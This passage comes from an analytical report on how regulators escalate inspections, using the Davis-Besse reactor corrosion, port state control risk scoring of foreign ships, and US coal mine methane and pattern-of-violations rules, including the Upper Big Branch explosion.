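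The NRC also inspected the plant less because of its good reputation. In 1999 it spent 1,422 inspection hours there, against an average of 2,558 at single-reactor sites in the region. For about a year, the site had one resident inspector instead of two. Regional managers were busy with three other plants in long shutdowns. Concentrating inspections on the worst plants makes sense, as the results from India suggest, but only if the regulator knows which plants are getting worse.

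### A limit on a level and a test for a trend

The leakage rules at Davis-Besse all limited the current level of leakage. None tested for a trend by comparing leakage with the plant's own past, so the rules allowed a large relative rise at a plant that normally leaked very little.

If a plant's long-term average leakage is 0.05 gallons a minute, leakage could grow tenfold before it reached the indicator's threshold and twentyfold before it reached the licence limit. A simple trend rule might require an investigation when leakage is more than double the long-term average, or 0.1 gallons a minute at this plant, for three months in a row.

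At Davis-Besse, such a rule would have triggered an investigation around the end of 1998, after leakage had risen about tenfold in four months. It would also have kept the investigation open after the relief valves were repaired in 1999, because leakage was still at least three times its old average.

The rule has to compare each month with a period before the decline began, and someone has to keep the bad months out of the average. If the rule had compared each month with the previous six, the drop from 0.8 to below 0.3 gallons a minute would have looked like an improvement.

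A trend rule would have drawbacks too. Reactors have many harmless small leaks, such as those around valves, and people would often end up searching for those under a rule that triggers at 0.1 gallons a minute. The rule could also miss a leaking nozzle. The task force noted that the fastest corrosion in the tests could come from leaks too small for the plants' equipment to measure. For those leaks, the rust on the filters and the deposits on the lid were better evidence than the leak rate.

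### The decision to let the reactor run

Problems at another plant prompted the inspection that led to the discovery. In spring 2001, operators of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles that could have made a nozzle break off. In August, the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. By the end of November, operators had found cracks at every other reactor of Davis-Besse's design.

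FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown on 31 March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant by the end of December, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February. In return, FirstEnergy agreed to run the lid at a lower temperature and to examine every nozzle.

NRC staff based the decision to allow seven more weeks of operation on the chance that a cracked nozzle would fail in that time. They did not consider corrosion of the lid. Some staff disagreed, mainly because they distrusted the models of crack growth. GAO concluded that the risk estimate was too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the risk the NRC generally accepts. The agency had no guidance on when to shut a plant, so its staff used guidance written for licence changes. They did not set out their reasons until more than a year later.

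The NRC's Inspector General reported in December 2002 that staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern about the cost to FirstEnergy, according to ENR, a construction trade magazine. The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied for the commissioners in a memorandum, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*. He accepted one of the five findings in part and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". A critique published by the anti-nuclear group NIRS went further than the Inspector General and accused the NRC of knowingly violating its own safety policies.

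The NRC also had incomplete information. FirstEnergy told the agency that some acid remained on the lid, but showed it photographs of clean nozzles rather than the videotapes of the deposits. The task force thought the NRC might have found the damage a few months earlier if it had known all the facts.

In 2004 the NRC estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months in operation after 16 February 2002. The estimate was preliminary and very uncertain. If the lower figure is right, the lid could have failed about two weeks after the date FirstEnergy originally wanted.

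### Competing explanations

The lack of an indicator for this failure at most partly explains why inspection missed the corrosion. People at the plant saw the deposits, the clogged coolers and the rust. The leakage indicator did not distinguish a cracked nozzle from a dripping valve, and the engineering code let examiners look for leaks without removing the insulation. The NRC had an optional procedure for inspecting how plants controlled boric acid, but inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years, and the agency cancelled it in September 2001 for lack of use.

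The task force put more weight on the failure to put these signs together. By April 2000 the resident inspectors knew most or all of what they needed:

- The plant had been leaking for years, and nobody could find the source.
- Carbon steel was corroding somewhere in the containment building.
- Acid had built up on the lid at three refuelling outages in a row, although the joints that the plant blamed were barely leaking.

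FirstEnergy similarly said that its staff had recognised each problem but not their "collective significance", according to Nuclear Engineering International. The inspectors the task force interviewed had no training in boric acid corrosion, which made the connection harder to see. But NRC officials told GAO that even if better-informed colleagues had heard about the signs, the agency would have acted only if it considered them significant safety concerns. So sharing the information might not have been enough. The NRC also needed a rule that made a long-unexplained problem a reason to inspect.

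The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers a third explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle accident. She uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for a process in which people accept a departure from what they expected, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. NASA's engineers had come to accept damage to the booster rockets' seals in this way.

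As soon as one cleaning of the air coolers at Davis-Besse was finished, the engineer in charge filed the paperwork for the next, and the plant scheduled other maintenance to coincide with the cleanings. The NRC task force wrote that the symptoms had become part of "the normal routine of everyday plant operation".

Staff probably knew what red-brown deposits meant. In 1998 boric acid dissolved all of one nut on a valve at the plant and 93% of another. FirstEnergy then trained and tested staff on recognising the signs of corrosion, and some of them worked on the lid in 2000. In May 2001 a Davis-Besse engineer presented the lessons at an industry workshop and ended with a slide that read "May your boric acid always be white!"

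There is also good evidence of production pressure at the plant. One manager said the schedule influenced the decision not to clean the lid completely in 2000. The cleaning equipment was taken away after one day, before anyone had consulted the engineer leading the work. Between 1991 and 2001 the engineering budget fell by almost 60% after inflation, and the number of engineering staff fell from 218 to 123. At least 11 times, FirstEnergy put off cutting larger inspection openings.

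The NRC's senior resident inspector didn't tell his supervisor about the deposits in 2000. His trust in the plant seems to explain this better than production pressure does, since restarting the reactor wasn't his job. The NRC had left it to his judgement whether to report the deposits, so nobody else checked his decision.

### What changed afterwards

A week after the discovery, the NRC sent in an augmented inspection team. Senior managers also applied the agency's special oversight process for plants that are shut down with performance problems, even though Davis-Besse had no significant finding, which was one of the conditions. The task force recommended removing that condition. The plant stayed closed for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

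The task force made 51 recommendations. Senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page. Several of the recommendations were aimed at slow degradation. One was that the NRC set action levels for rising leakage, so that it would become more involved as a plant's leakage got worse. Others were to follow up issues that had not yet become findings and to assess the safety implications of a plant's long-unresolved problems.

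The Inspector General investigated the April 2000 outage separately. Collins (2004), writing for the NRC's staff in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, agreed that the agency needed to get better at identifying such problems. Bell (2004) replied in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that the staff's response acknowledged "an institutional failure" by the NRC.

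By 2004 the NRC required more thorough examinations of reactor lids and had trained inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion, but more than half of its planned actions were still incomplete. GAO judged that severe lid corrosion was unlikely to recur soon. It was less confident about other kinds of decline, because the NRC's process for assessing plants was still inadequate for detecting early signs of deteriorating safety.

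GAO recommended that the NRC develop a method for detecting such signs. The NRC refused, arguing that involvement in the parts of a plant's operations that could give early warning would amount to managing the plant. GAO replied that the NRC would only analyse data for changes in how an operator performed or approached safety, and would not tell it how to run the plant. The NRC (2004) also objected that GAO's draft was not balanced.

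## Ships in port and the rule of clear grounds

The inspectors at Davis-Besse were free to look at the reactor lid, but no rule required them to. Inspectors who board a foreign merchant ship can't legally examine it in depth without a reason.

The limit exists because another country has already certified the ship. The country that registers a ship, its flag state, is responsible for surveying it and issuing its safety certificates, and often delegates this work to private classification societies. SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, obliges other countries to accept these certificates unless the ship's condition clearly differs from them. The country the ship visits, the port state, can therefore make only a brief check. Risk4Sea's *2.4 Clear Grounds* reproduces the rule from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency. Under this rule, inspectors should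 verify that the certificates are valid and form an impression of the ship, its equipment and its crew. They can go further only if they have "clear grounds" for believing that the ship doesn't substantially match its certificates.

A ship can visit many countries in a year, and it would lose a lot of time if each one repeated the flag state's survey. But a ship with good certificates can still be badly maintained or run. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) is an agreement under which 27 maritime authorities in Europe and Canada share port inspections. In autumn 2025 its inspectors ran a campaign on ballast water treatment. The Paris MoU (2026) reported that most ships had the right documents, but that often the equipment didn't work properly or the crew didn't know the procedures.

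### What counts as clear grounds

Under the Paris MoU's *General Principles to be Applied in a PSC Inspection* (2026), clear grounds exist when an inspector finds "evidence which in their professional judgement warrants a more detailed inspection". The Paris MoU's *Annex 9 Inspection Type and Clear Grounds* gives examples:

- The certificates contain inaccuracies, or someone obtained one by fraud.
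- Crew members can't communicate with each other.
- Crew members don't know their duties in a fire.
- The ship lacks major equipment that the treaties require.
- The ship has no records of the crew's hours of work or rest.
- The inspector's "general impressions and observations" suggest serious deterioration of the hull.

Inspectors need little judgment to tell that a record is missing, but more to assess the state of the hull. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/16/EC* (2009) contains a similar list for the European Union. One of its examples, too much oxygen in the inert gas that keeps a tanker's cargo from exploding, can be measured. Both lists give only examples, so an inspector can also act on evidence that nobody anticipated.

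Once an inspector has found clear grounds, a more detailed inspection must follow, but whether the grounds are clear is a matter of judgement. An inspector who wants to avoid a delay or an argument can decide that the evidence isn't strong enough, much as the senior resident inspector at Davis-Besse decided that the deposits weren't significant.

Small faults can add up to clear grounds. International rules require the operators of most ships to have a safety management system. Inspectors consider deficiencies "individually or collectively", and if these suggest that the system isn't working, they must inspect the ship in more detail. One possible sign is a fault that was also found at the previous inspection.

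The Paris MoU's *Guidance on type of inspections* takes the same approach to engine rooms. Leaking pumps, dirty gauges and disconnected safety devices are reasons to read the log of machinery failures and ask the crew to run the machines. Many temporary repairs suggest that the operator is reluctant to make permanent ones. Nobody connected the minor symptoms at Davis-Besse in this way. But the guidance sets no number of faults at which an inspector must connect them.

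### From a first look to detention

| Stage | What leads to it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Initial inspection | A routine visit to a ship that doesn't qualify for an expanded inspection | Inspectors check certificates, old deficiencies and the general condition of the bridge, living quarters, galley, decks and engine room |
| More detailed inspection | Clear grounds, or a flag state that hasn't joined all the treaties the port state has | Inspectors examine the suspect area in depth and other areas at random, and watch the crew carry out at least one task |
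| Expanded inspection | A routine visit to a high-risk ship, or to a tanker, gas carrier, bulk carrier or passenger ship more than 12 years old | Inspectors check 14 risk areas, with specific tests in many of them |
| Detention | Deficiencies that are clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment | The ship stays until the crew or a yard has removed the hazard, or until it can safely sail for repairs |

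An expanded inspection doesn't require any suspicion. The inspectors hold a fire drill and simulate a blackout to see whether the emergency generator starts. They also test the emergency steering and check the crew's employment agreements. If they find clear grounds in any area, they can examine it in more depth.

The random part of a more detailed inspection can find problems that give no outward sign. It also keeps a crew from preparing only the areas it expects inspectors to visit. Inspectors choose from 14 areas, including structural condition, fire safety, navigation equipment and pollution prevention, but the rules don't fix how many to choose. If an inspector has clear grounds about fire safety and picks three of the other 13 areas at random, the chance that structural condition is among them is 3 in 13, or 23%.

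Repeated detentions lead to a ban from the region's ports. *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 2* (2025), a notice from the British inspection authority, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, sets a minimum of three months for a first ban and 12 months for a second. Before a ban is lifted, the ship must also meet other conditions and undergo an expanded inspection.

### Risk points and inspection intervals

Before 2011, each member country aimed to inspect 25% of the ships that visited it. The UK P&I Club's *New Inspection Regime* (2010) describes the system that replaced this target. The countries now share the goal of inspecting every ship that visits the region, and a ship's risk profile determines how often it is inspected.

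A database recalculates the profile every day. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile* lists the current points. The European Parliament and Council changed them in Directive (EU) 2024/3099 *amending Directive 2009/16/EC on port State control* (2024), and the Paris MoU plans to apply the changes from 6 July 2027.

| Condition | Points now | Points from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker, gas carrier, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 | 1 |
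| More than 12 years old | 1 | 1 |
| Flag with a poor detention record | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Poorly performing classification society | 1 | 1 |
| Poorly performing shipping company | 2 | 2 |
| Two or more detentions in 36 months | 1 | 1 |
| More than six deficiencies in any one inspection in 36 months | 0 | 1 |
| More than two environmental deficiencies in any one inspection in 36 months | 0 | 1 |

A ship with five or more points is high risk. To count as low risk, a ship needs a flag, classification society and company with good records, and no more than five deficiencies in any inspection in the past 36 months. All other ships are standard risk. The five-point cut-off for high risk is a policy choice. The West and Central African scheme, set out in the Abuja MoU's *Annex 7 8 New Inspection Regime NIR Ship Risk Profile Selection Scheme* (2023), uses four.

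The profile sets two dates for a ship's next routine inspection. If the ship calls at a port in the region, inspectors may board it after the first date and must board it after the second.

| Profile | May inspect after | Must inspect after |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 5 months | 6 months |
| Standard risk | 10 months | 12 months |
| Low risk | 24 months | 36 months |

Under the 2024 directive, a country can miss up to 10% of the ships it must inspect, whatever their risk. The older text, which appears in the Council of the European Union's *Comments from Denmark* (2023), allowed it to miss only 5% of high-risk ships.

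Some events can prompt an inspection outside the usual intervals. "Overriding factors" require inspectors to board the ship, however recent its last inspection. They include a collision or grounding on the way to port, dangerous manoeuvring, and the loss of the ship's classification for safety reasons. "Unexpected factors" allow an extra inspection but do not require one. Examples are a pilot's report that something seems wrong with the ship, a complaint from the crew, or a problem with dangerous cargo. Both kinds count as clear grounds, so the inspection that follows is at least a more detailed one.

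### One bulk carrier under both sets of rules

A hypothetical 18-year-old bulk carrier sails under a flag with one of the worst detention records. Its company and classification society are average, and the ship has never been detained. Inspectors last visited seven months ago and found three minor deficiencies.

Under the current rules the ship gets two points for its type, one for its age and two for its flag, and the total of five makes it high risk. Because more than six months have passed, inspectors at its next port must carry out an expanded inspection.

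From July 2027 the same ship would get one point for its type and four in total, which would make it standard risk. Inspectors could not choose it for a routine inspection for another three months. When they did board, they would still carry out an expanded inspection, because it is a bulk carrier more than 12 years old. If the last visit had found seven deficiencies instead of three, the ship would have five points under the new rules and inspectors would have to board it now.

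The new points give more weight to the ship's own inspection record. At present, only one of the nine possible points depends on that record, but from 2027 three of the ten will.

The directive also requires at least two inspectors for an expanded inspection wherever possible. Flag states will be listed as high, medium or low performance instead of white, grey or black. The method for rating classification societies will also change, and the Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* explains that the first ratings will use only one year of data. Ratings will not cover three years until July 2029.

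### The Erika and hidden corrosion

The oil tanker *Erika*, built in 1975, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. French investigators blamed corrosion that had weakened the structure around a ballast tank. The ship had valid certificates and had passed inspections in port. The EU responded in 2001 by requiring expanded inspections of older oil tankers and several other types of ship.

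Age and elapsed time are useful triggers for catching this kind of decline because they don't depend on anyone noticing a symptom. Steel corrodes as a ship gets older, and the corrosion may not be visible to a visitor walking the deck. Under today's rules a tanker of the *Erika*'s age would get an expanded inspection at every routine visit, however good its papers looked.

That inspection could still miss the corrosion. On a bulk carrier, for example, inspectors have to examine at least one ballast tank, but they can do so from the manhole. They enter the tank only if they have clear grounds, based on what they can see and on the ship's survey records. The steel thickness measurements in those records come from surveys that the flag state or classification society oversees. If the surveys are poor, the inspectors may lack the evidence they need to enter the tank.

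The age trigger is also crude. A ship gets one point for being over 12 years old and no more as it ages, so a 13-year-old ship and a 30-year-old ship score the same for age.

The risk profile also does not test for a trend. The Paris MoU describes an inspection as a "snapshot" of the ship's condition. Inspectors look up the ship's history before they board, but the points depend on fixed levels. A low-risk ship could have no deficiencies at one inspection, two at the next and five at the third, and still be low risk. The leakage limits at Davis-Besse had the same weakness, although the maximum interval between ship inspections at least guarantees that someone returns.

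An extra inspection can even delay the next expanded inspection. Suppose a 15-year-old standard-risk tanker has an expanded inspection in January and a collision in October. Inspectors must board it after the collision, but they can choose a more detailed inspection focused on the damage. That visit resets the interval, so the next expanded inspection may not be due until the following October, 21 months after the last one.

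### Do the risk scores find worse ships?

The points for ship type match the detention figures poorly. According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), inspectors detained 6.8% of the general cargo ships they inspected, 5.4% of bulk carriers and 1.4% of gas carriers. Tankers and gas carriers together had a detention rate of 2.6%. General cargo ships accounted for 41% of all detentions but get no points for their type, while gas carriers get two.

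One defence of this is that a tanker or passenger ship can do much more harm if it sinks, so it may deserve a closer look even if it is less likely to be in poor condition. The strict inspections might also be why tankers have so few detentions. But if the aim is to find ships in poor condition, cutting the points for type from two to one looks sensible.

A ship's flag is a better predictor. Between 2023 and 2025, ships with black-listed flags accounted for about 5% of inspections and 20% of detentions. This is partly circular, since flags are black-listed because inspectors detain their ships. But the worst records persist from year to year. Inspectors detained 24.1% of the Comoros-flagged ships they inspected in 2024 and 23.6% in 2025. For Tanzania the rates were 25.4% and 28.2%. The rate for Belize, however, fell by half.

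The Paris MoU sets the threshold for the black list with a formula that limits false alarms. It treats a detention rate of 7% as acceptable and allows for chance. If *N* is the number of inspections over three years, a flag joins the list when its detentions exceed:

0.07*N* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.07 × 0.93)

For Comoros, with 254 inspections, the limit was 25 detentions, and its ships had 59. A flag whose true detention rate was exactly 7% would be listed by chance about 5% of the time.

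The limit for the white list comes from a similar formula that subtracts the allowance for chance. Because 7% is well above the average rate of about 4%, a large flag with 5,000 inspections could double its detention rate from 3% to 6% and stay on the white list. Panama is on that list with a rate of 5.9%.

It is harder to establish whether inspections improve ships. A regulator could check whether ships have fewer deficiencies at their next inspection, but this can exaggerate the benefit, since a ship in unusually bad shape at one inspection will tend to look better at the next anyway. Different inspectors may also look for different things.

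The Tokyo MoU, the Asia-Pacific counterpart of the Paris MoU, cites casualties instead. According to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, a falling casualty rate and its strong correlation with the detention rate prove that inspections have helped to eliminate substandard ships. The correlation can't prove this, because newer ships or better navigation equipment could have reduced both rates.

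### What the detention rate shows

Paris MoU inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025. They found at least one deficiency in 60% of inspections and detained the ship in 688, or 4.18%. The detention rate was 3.86% in 2023 and 4.03% in 2024. The Paris MoU's leaders consider the rise a possible sign that standards are slipping.

The increase since 2023 is small enough to be chance. With about 16,500 inspections a year, two years with the same underlying rate will often differ by 0.2 percentage points. The rise from 2.99% in 2019 is much too large to be chance, although the rate had been almost 3.9% in 2016 and 2017. No single type of deficiency accounts for the recent increase, so a trigger based on only one area, such as fire safety, might not have detected it.

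Even a real rise in the detention rate could come from better targeting rather than worse ships, because inspectors choose ships partly by risk. Comparisons between regions have the same problem. The U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) gives a detention rate of only 0.85%, but the two systems may select ships differently or detain them for different reasons. If inspectors also boarded a random sample of ships each year, regardless of their risk scores, they could measure the condition of the fleet and how much the scores help.

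Such a sample would still leave out ships that sail through the region's waters without calling at its ports. The Paris MoU is increasingly concerned about these ships, some of which may be substandard. Its inspectors can't use an age limit, a risk score or clear grounds on a ship that never comes into port.

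## US coal mines, methane limits and patterns of violations

A mine operator can't avoid strict inspectors by moving the mine, the way a shipowner can keep a bad ship away from strict ports. The Mine Act of 1977 requires the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the Department of Labor, to inspect every underground mine in full at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. The Act also contains two escalation triggers, one based on how much explosive gas the mine releases and the other on how often the operator breaks safety rules.

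### Methane limits

Coal releases methane as miners cut it. Section 103(i) of the Act requires extra "spot" inspections of all or part of a mine that gives off a lot of gas. PolicyRisk's *Title 30, Mineral Lands and Mining* summarises the limits. The last column assumes 250 working days a year.

| Methane released in 24 hours | Minimum frequency | Spot inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200,000 cubic feet | Every 15 working days | About 17 |
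| More than 500,000 cubic feet | Every 10 working days | 25 |
| More than 1,000,000 cubic feet | Every 5 working days | 50 |

The trigger is mandatory. The Act also requires the visits to come at irregular intervals, which makes it harder for an operator to prepare. This requirement is quoted in a decision of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent body that hears disputes between MSHA and mine operators.

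This trigger does not depend on fault, so equally gassy mines get the same visits whether their records are perfect or terrible. Like the age rule for ships, it works even if nobody has noticed anything wrong. But the schedule changes only when methane crosses a fixed level. A mine's methane could rise from 210,000 to 490,000 cubic feet a day without changing the schedule, and there is no further step above a million.

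The trigger also depends on how much gas a mine releases, not how much builds up inside it. Strong ventilation can make a gassy mine fairly safe, while a mine with less gas can be dangerous if a roof fall blocks the airflow.

A recent ignition or explosion can also put a mine on the five-day schedule. In one case before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an operator argued that MSHA could not legally keep its mine on that schedule indefinitely. The Act refers to ignitions "during the previous five years", and one question was what this limit meant for ending the inspections.

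### From a citation to a pattern

When inspectors find a violation, they issue a citation. If the violation is reasonably likely to cause a serious injury or illness, they mark it "significant and substantial". These violations can start two chains of escalation.

Section 104(d) covers "unwarrantable failure" to comply, which means conduct worse than ordinary carelessness. The first serious violation of this kind brings a citation. If inspectors find another unwarrantable failure within 90 days, they order miners out of the affected area until the operator has fixed the problem. Similar violations then bring further withdrawal orders until an inspection of the mine finds none.

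Section 104(e) allows MSHA to notify an operator that it has a "pattern of violations". Any serious violation that inspectors find in the next 90 days then leads to a withdrawal order, even if the operator was only slightly careless. After the first order, every further serious violation brings another. According to MSHA's *Pattern of Violations* (2013), the investigation of the Scotia mine disaster showed Congress why this power was necessary.

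A mine under a pattern notice is treated much like a firm in Harrington's second group, but faces closures instead of larger fines. The notice increases the penalty for violations but doesn't require inspectors to look at anything new.

A notice ends if inspectors issue no withdrawal order for 90 days, or if they inspect the entire mine and find no serious violations. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, predicted in 2010 that getting a notice lifted would be "extraordinarily difficult and very likely impossible". Violation rates give this some support. In 2016, according to MSHA, inspectors recorded 2.12 serious violations per 100 inspection hours in underground coal mines. If violations turned up at random at that rate, a full inspection would find none only 12% of the time if it lasted 100 hours, and 0.2% of the time if it lasted 300. An operator facing closures would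 presumably try harder than average, but it would need far fewer serious violations than average to get the notice lifted.

### One mine's record

MSHA's *Pattern of Violations (POV)* (2021) lists the two sets of criteria that MSHA uses to screen mines. A mine that meets every criterion in either set receives further consideration. Some criteria count "elevated" citations and orders, which MSHA issues for unwarrantable failures, untrained miners, imminent danger or failure to fix an earlier violation.

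In a hypothetical underground coal mine, inspectors spent 1,500 hours in the past year. They issued 90 citations and orders for serious violations, 27 of which involved high negligence or reckless disregard. They issued 12 elevated citations and orders. The mine's injuries were more severe than average.

| Criterion, over 12 months | This mine | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1: at least 50 serious violations | 90 | Yes |
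| Set 1: at least 8 serious violations per 100 inspection hours, or at least 25% with high negligence or reckless disregard | 6 per 100 hours; 30% | Yes |
| Set 1: at least 0.5 elevated actions per 100 inspection hours | 0.8 | Yes |
| Set 1: injury severity above average for this type of mine | Above average | Yes |
| Set 2: at least 100 serious violations | 90 | No |
| Set 2: at least 40 elevated actions | 12 | No |

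The mine meets the first set, so MSHA would consider a notice. If inspectors had spent 2,500 hours there and found nothing more, the elevated rate would be 0.48 per 100 hours and the mine would not qualify, although it would be no safer.

The operator could also avoid a warning by hiding injuries, because it reports them itself. Safety+Health's *MSHA puts two former Massey mines on potential POV notice* describes two West Virginia mines that received no warning in a November 2010 screening. MSHA then audited their records and found 24 injuries that the mines had failed to report or had reported inaccurately. These injuries had caused 1,125 lost workdays.

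The threshold of 8 serious violations per 100 hours is also stricter for some kinds of mine than for others. It was almost four times the national rate for underground coal mines in 2016, but below the national rate of 10.37 for surface mines producing metal and other minerals. An ordinary quarry could therefore exceed the threshold, although it would be unlikely to have 50 serious violations in a year.

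None of the criteria tests for a trend. A mine with 20 serious violations one year, 30 the next and 45 the year after would never meet either set of criteria. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) describes a 1980 MSHA proposal under which a worsening trend of serious violations could itself show a pattern. Most comments opposed it as complex, vague and too statistical, and MSHA withdrew it in 1985.

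### Delay through legal contest

MSHA issued a rule in 1990, nearly 13 years after the Act, with two restrictions that Congress hadn't asked for. MSHA would count only citations and orders that had become final, meaning that no legal challenge was still open. It would also warn an operator of a "potential" pattern and allow time for improvement before issuing a real notice.

At hearings in 1989, the mining industry supported counting only final citations, and the unions opposed this. Some commenters warned that operators would contest every serious citation to delay the trigger. MSHA replied that operators needed clear notice of what would count because the penalty was so severe.

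An underground mine met the criteria MSHA adopted in 2007 only if it had more than 20 final citations or orders for serious violations within two years, among other conditions. Suppose inspectors begin issuing three a month. If each became final at once, the mine would pass 20 in the seventh month. If the operator contests all of them and each case takes 18 months, the mine would not pass 20 until the 25th month. The criteria also required a poor record in the most recent six months, and by then the operator may have improved enough that the mine no longer meets that condition.

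The Office of Inspector General applied the 2007 criteria to MSHA's data for May 2010 and got a list of 21 mines. When it included citations and orders that were not yet final, the list grew to 91. Some contested citations would not have been upheld, so delays in finalizing citations don't explain the whole difference. But counting only final citations and orders clearly kept many mines off the list.

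Few of the mines that MSHA did identify faced any consequences. Between 2007 and 2009:

- MSHA's computer program identified 89 mines in five screenings.
- MSHA sent warnings to 68 of them.
- District managers recommended 9 of those for a pattern notice.
- MSHA enforced a notice against none.

Ten mines met the criteria but received no warning because of a quota. In one screening, managers allowed no more than one mine per field office and three per district, because monitoring each mine took a lot of work. A mine's chance of a warning therefore depended partly on how many other mines in the same field office or district met the criteria.

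Actual or expected legal challenges stopped six of the nine recommended notices. At three mines, the department's lawyers reviewed the citations, expecting operators to challenge them, and MSHA changed some as a result. At the other three, the commission modified citations or orders. One of those three mines had already received its notice, in 2008, and MSHA then dropped the matter. It was the only pattern notice issued in the Act's first 32 years.

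### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, methane ignited at a coal-cutting machine in the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. The fire set off a small gas explosion, which grew into a much larger coal dust explosion. It killed 29 miners, more than any other US coal mine disaster in nearly 40 years. The mine belonged to a subsidiary of Massey Energy.

MSHA knew that Upper Big Branch had a terrible record. In its internal review, MSHA (2012) reported that inspectors had cited 684 violations at the mine in the 18 months before the explosion, 56 of them unwarrantable failures. In fiscal year 2009, the mine received more citations and orders under section 104(d) than any other mine in the country. Inspectors also made spot visits under section 103(i), so two of the Act's escalation mechanisms were already in use there.

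The pattern-of-violations trigger was not applied to the Upper Big Branch mine in 2007 or 2009. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that the mine had met the criteria in 2007, but that Massey reduced the most serious violations and avoided a notice. The autumn 2009 screening should have flagged the mine again. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Statement of US Secretary of Labor Hilda L. Solis* (2010), the computer program left out final orders that an operator had neither contested nor paid after a first demand letter. Upper Big Branch had eight of these, and without them it stayed off the list. MSHA discovered the error a week after the explosion.

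Solis said that the error did not affect the disaster. If the mine had been warned, it would have had 90 days to cut its serious violations by 30% or bring them below the industry average. It cut them by nearly 65% between October and December 2009 without a warning, so it would have passed the test and would not have been under a pattern notice in April.

Solis's argument is probably right about the notice, but it doesn't show that the test was a good one. The mine would have passed easily, and it exploded about three months later. The 30% target was generous to the worst operators, since a mine with five times the average rate could pass while still at three and a half times the average. The argument also leaves out that a warning might have led Massey or MSHA to look harder at the mine.

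The Office of Inspector General found three more errors in the program. One could make it count citations that MSHA had withdrawn, another could make it count those of a mine's previous owner, and the third made it add up the wrong columns for metal and other non-coal mines. On the same test data, the original program listed 17 mines and the corrected one listed 21. The original had left out five coal mines and wrongly included one. Auditors found no problems with the underlying data, but MSHA had not developed or tested the program with the care normal for a major application.

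### What routine inspection missed

Inspectors completed six regular inspections of Upper Big Branch in those 18 months, and none covered the entire mine. The last one missed some areas that the explosion later passed through. All but one of the lead inspectors had joined MSHA after 2006, and the least experienced had been there for 13 months.

On 15 March 2010 an inspector collected samples to check whether the operator had spread enough powdered limestone to stop coal dust from exploding. The laboratory finished testing them two days after the explosion. Six of the 14 samples were too wet to test, and one of the other eight failed.

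MSHA had other ways to escalate but didn't use them. District staff failed to send eight violations to headquarters for review as possibly "flagrant", a category for the worst violations. The district also had too few staff for six investigations into whether managers had knowingly broken the rules.

MSHA also failed to keep track of an earlier warning. In 2004 its technical specialists investigated a rush of methane through cracks in the mine floor and suggested ways to deal with another, but the mine's ventilation plan never included these measures. By 2009 the officials who remembered the event had changed jobs, and their successors didn't know about it.

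The operator made inspection harder by alerting foremen when inspectors arrived, so that violations could be fixed before the inspectors got underground. It also left hazards out of the official record books, failed to report injuries and intimidated miners who might have complained.

The internal review found no evidence that MSHA's failings had caused the explosion. Four outside experts thought that this understated the agency's role. In the Independent Assessment Panel's *An Independent Panel Assessment of An Internal Review of MSHA Enforcement Actions* (2012), they agreed that the operator was to blame, but asked whether better enforcement could have prevented the disaster. They concentrated on hazards the operator couldn't have hidden:

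- Part of the mine lacked the roof supports that its plan required. Inspectors went there four times without citing this. If they had acted even once, the panel thought, the roof fall that reduced the airflow would have been unlikely, and methane would not have accumulated.
- Coal dust lay throughout the mine. If inspectors had acted on it in the preceding months, the operator would have had to make it harmless or stop work.

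The panel concluded that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it. This criticism is stronger than the one about the computer error because it doesn't depend on what Massey would have done after a warning. It also shows a weakness in any trigger that counts findings. Inspectors recorded hundreds of violations at Upper Big Branch but overlooked some of the most important conditions. A pattern notice would have brought heavier consequences for each serious violation they recorded, but it would not have addressed dust they hadn't cited.

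After the explosion, MSHA began "impact inspections" of mines with poor records or particular problems. According to MSHA's *Mine Inspections*, these take place at off-hours, sometimes with a large team, which gives operators less chance to prepare. By the end of 2011, MSHA had done 387 of them and found almost 7,700 violations, about 20 per inspection. Unlike a pattern notice, an impact inspection fully counts as deeper inspection, but MSHA uses judgement to decide which mines get one.

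### The 2013 rule

MSHA replaced the 2007 criteria in September 2010. The new version, published by the U.S. Department of Labor, already contained today's second set of criteria, with thresholds of 100 serious violations and 40 elevated actions. The restrictions in the 1990 rule remained until a new rule took effect on 25 March 2013. MSHA now counts citations and orders as soon as inspectors issue them and no longer has to send a warning before a pattern notice.

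The industry objected that this denied operators due process, because MSHA could now close parts of a mine based on a record the operator was still disputing. An operator that wins its case two years later can't recover the production it lost to the closure. The 2008 notice shows that the concern is real, since it rested partly on citations and orders that the commission later modified.

The reply is that waiting for every case to end defeats the purpose of a safety trigger, because miners remain exposed to the hazard during litigation and an operator could lengthen the delay by contesting more. A mistake also does limited harm, because a withdrawal order requires a new serious violation, covers only the affected area and ends when the operator fixes the problem. Operators can track their numbers in an online tool that MSHA updates monthly. If they carry out a corrective programme that MSHA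 has approved, the agency may postpone the notice or not issue it.

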